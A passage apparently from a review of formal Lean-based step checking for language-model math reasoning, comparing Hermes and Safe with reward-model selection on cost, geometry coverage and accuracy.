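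*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models that judge reasoning, separating *causality* (whether each step follows from what came before) from *coverage* (whether the essential steps are there). A step-by-step Lean check mainly tests causality.

Step checks also leave some steps undecided in areas where Lean is weak, such as geometry. Of 100 Hermes steps that were neither proved nor disproved, 30 were about geometry, compared with 7 of 100 proved steps.

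### What step checks cost

Checking the final answers of five sampled solutions takes at most five statements, one for each different answer. In a run on 500 training problems, Safe produced about 62 valid statements per problem. With a limit of 16 attempts per step, the prover averaged about 7. Lowering the limit to 8 reduced the average to 2.7, and the prover still proved over 80% of the statements. At that rate, 62 statements would take about 165 proof attempts. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a process reward model. For Llama-3-8B, they suggest that sampling more solutions and using a reward model that needs less compute may work as well.

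Hermes uses less computation because it writes one solution and checks only selected steps. Ospanov and colleagues estimate that its total computation, including the translator and prover, is close to that of one plain solution. This estimate is more plausible for DeepSeek-V3.1 than for Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as each of the two models used alongside it.

They also gave the selection methods more solutions to choose from. With Qwen3-8B, both ArmoRM and the upgraded Safe passed 92% accuracy when given 20 or more solutions. This was slightly higher than Hermes's accuracy with a single solution, but took about 28 times as many tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.1, neither method matched Hermes, even with 60 solutions.
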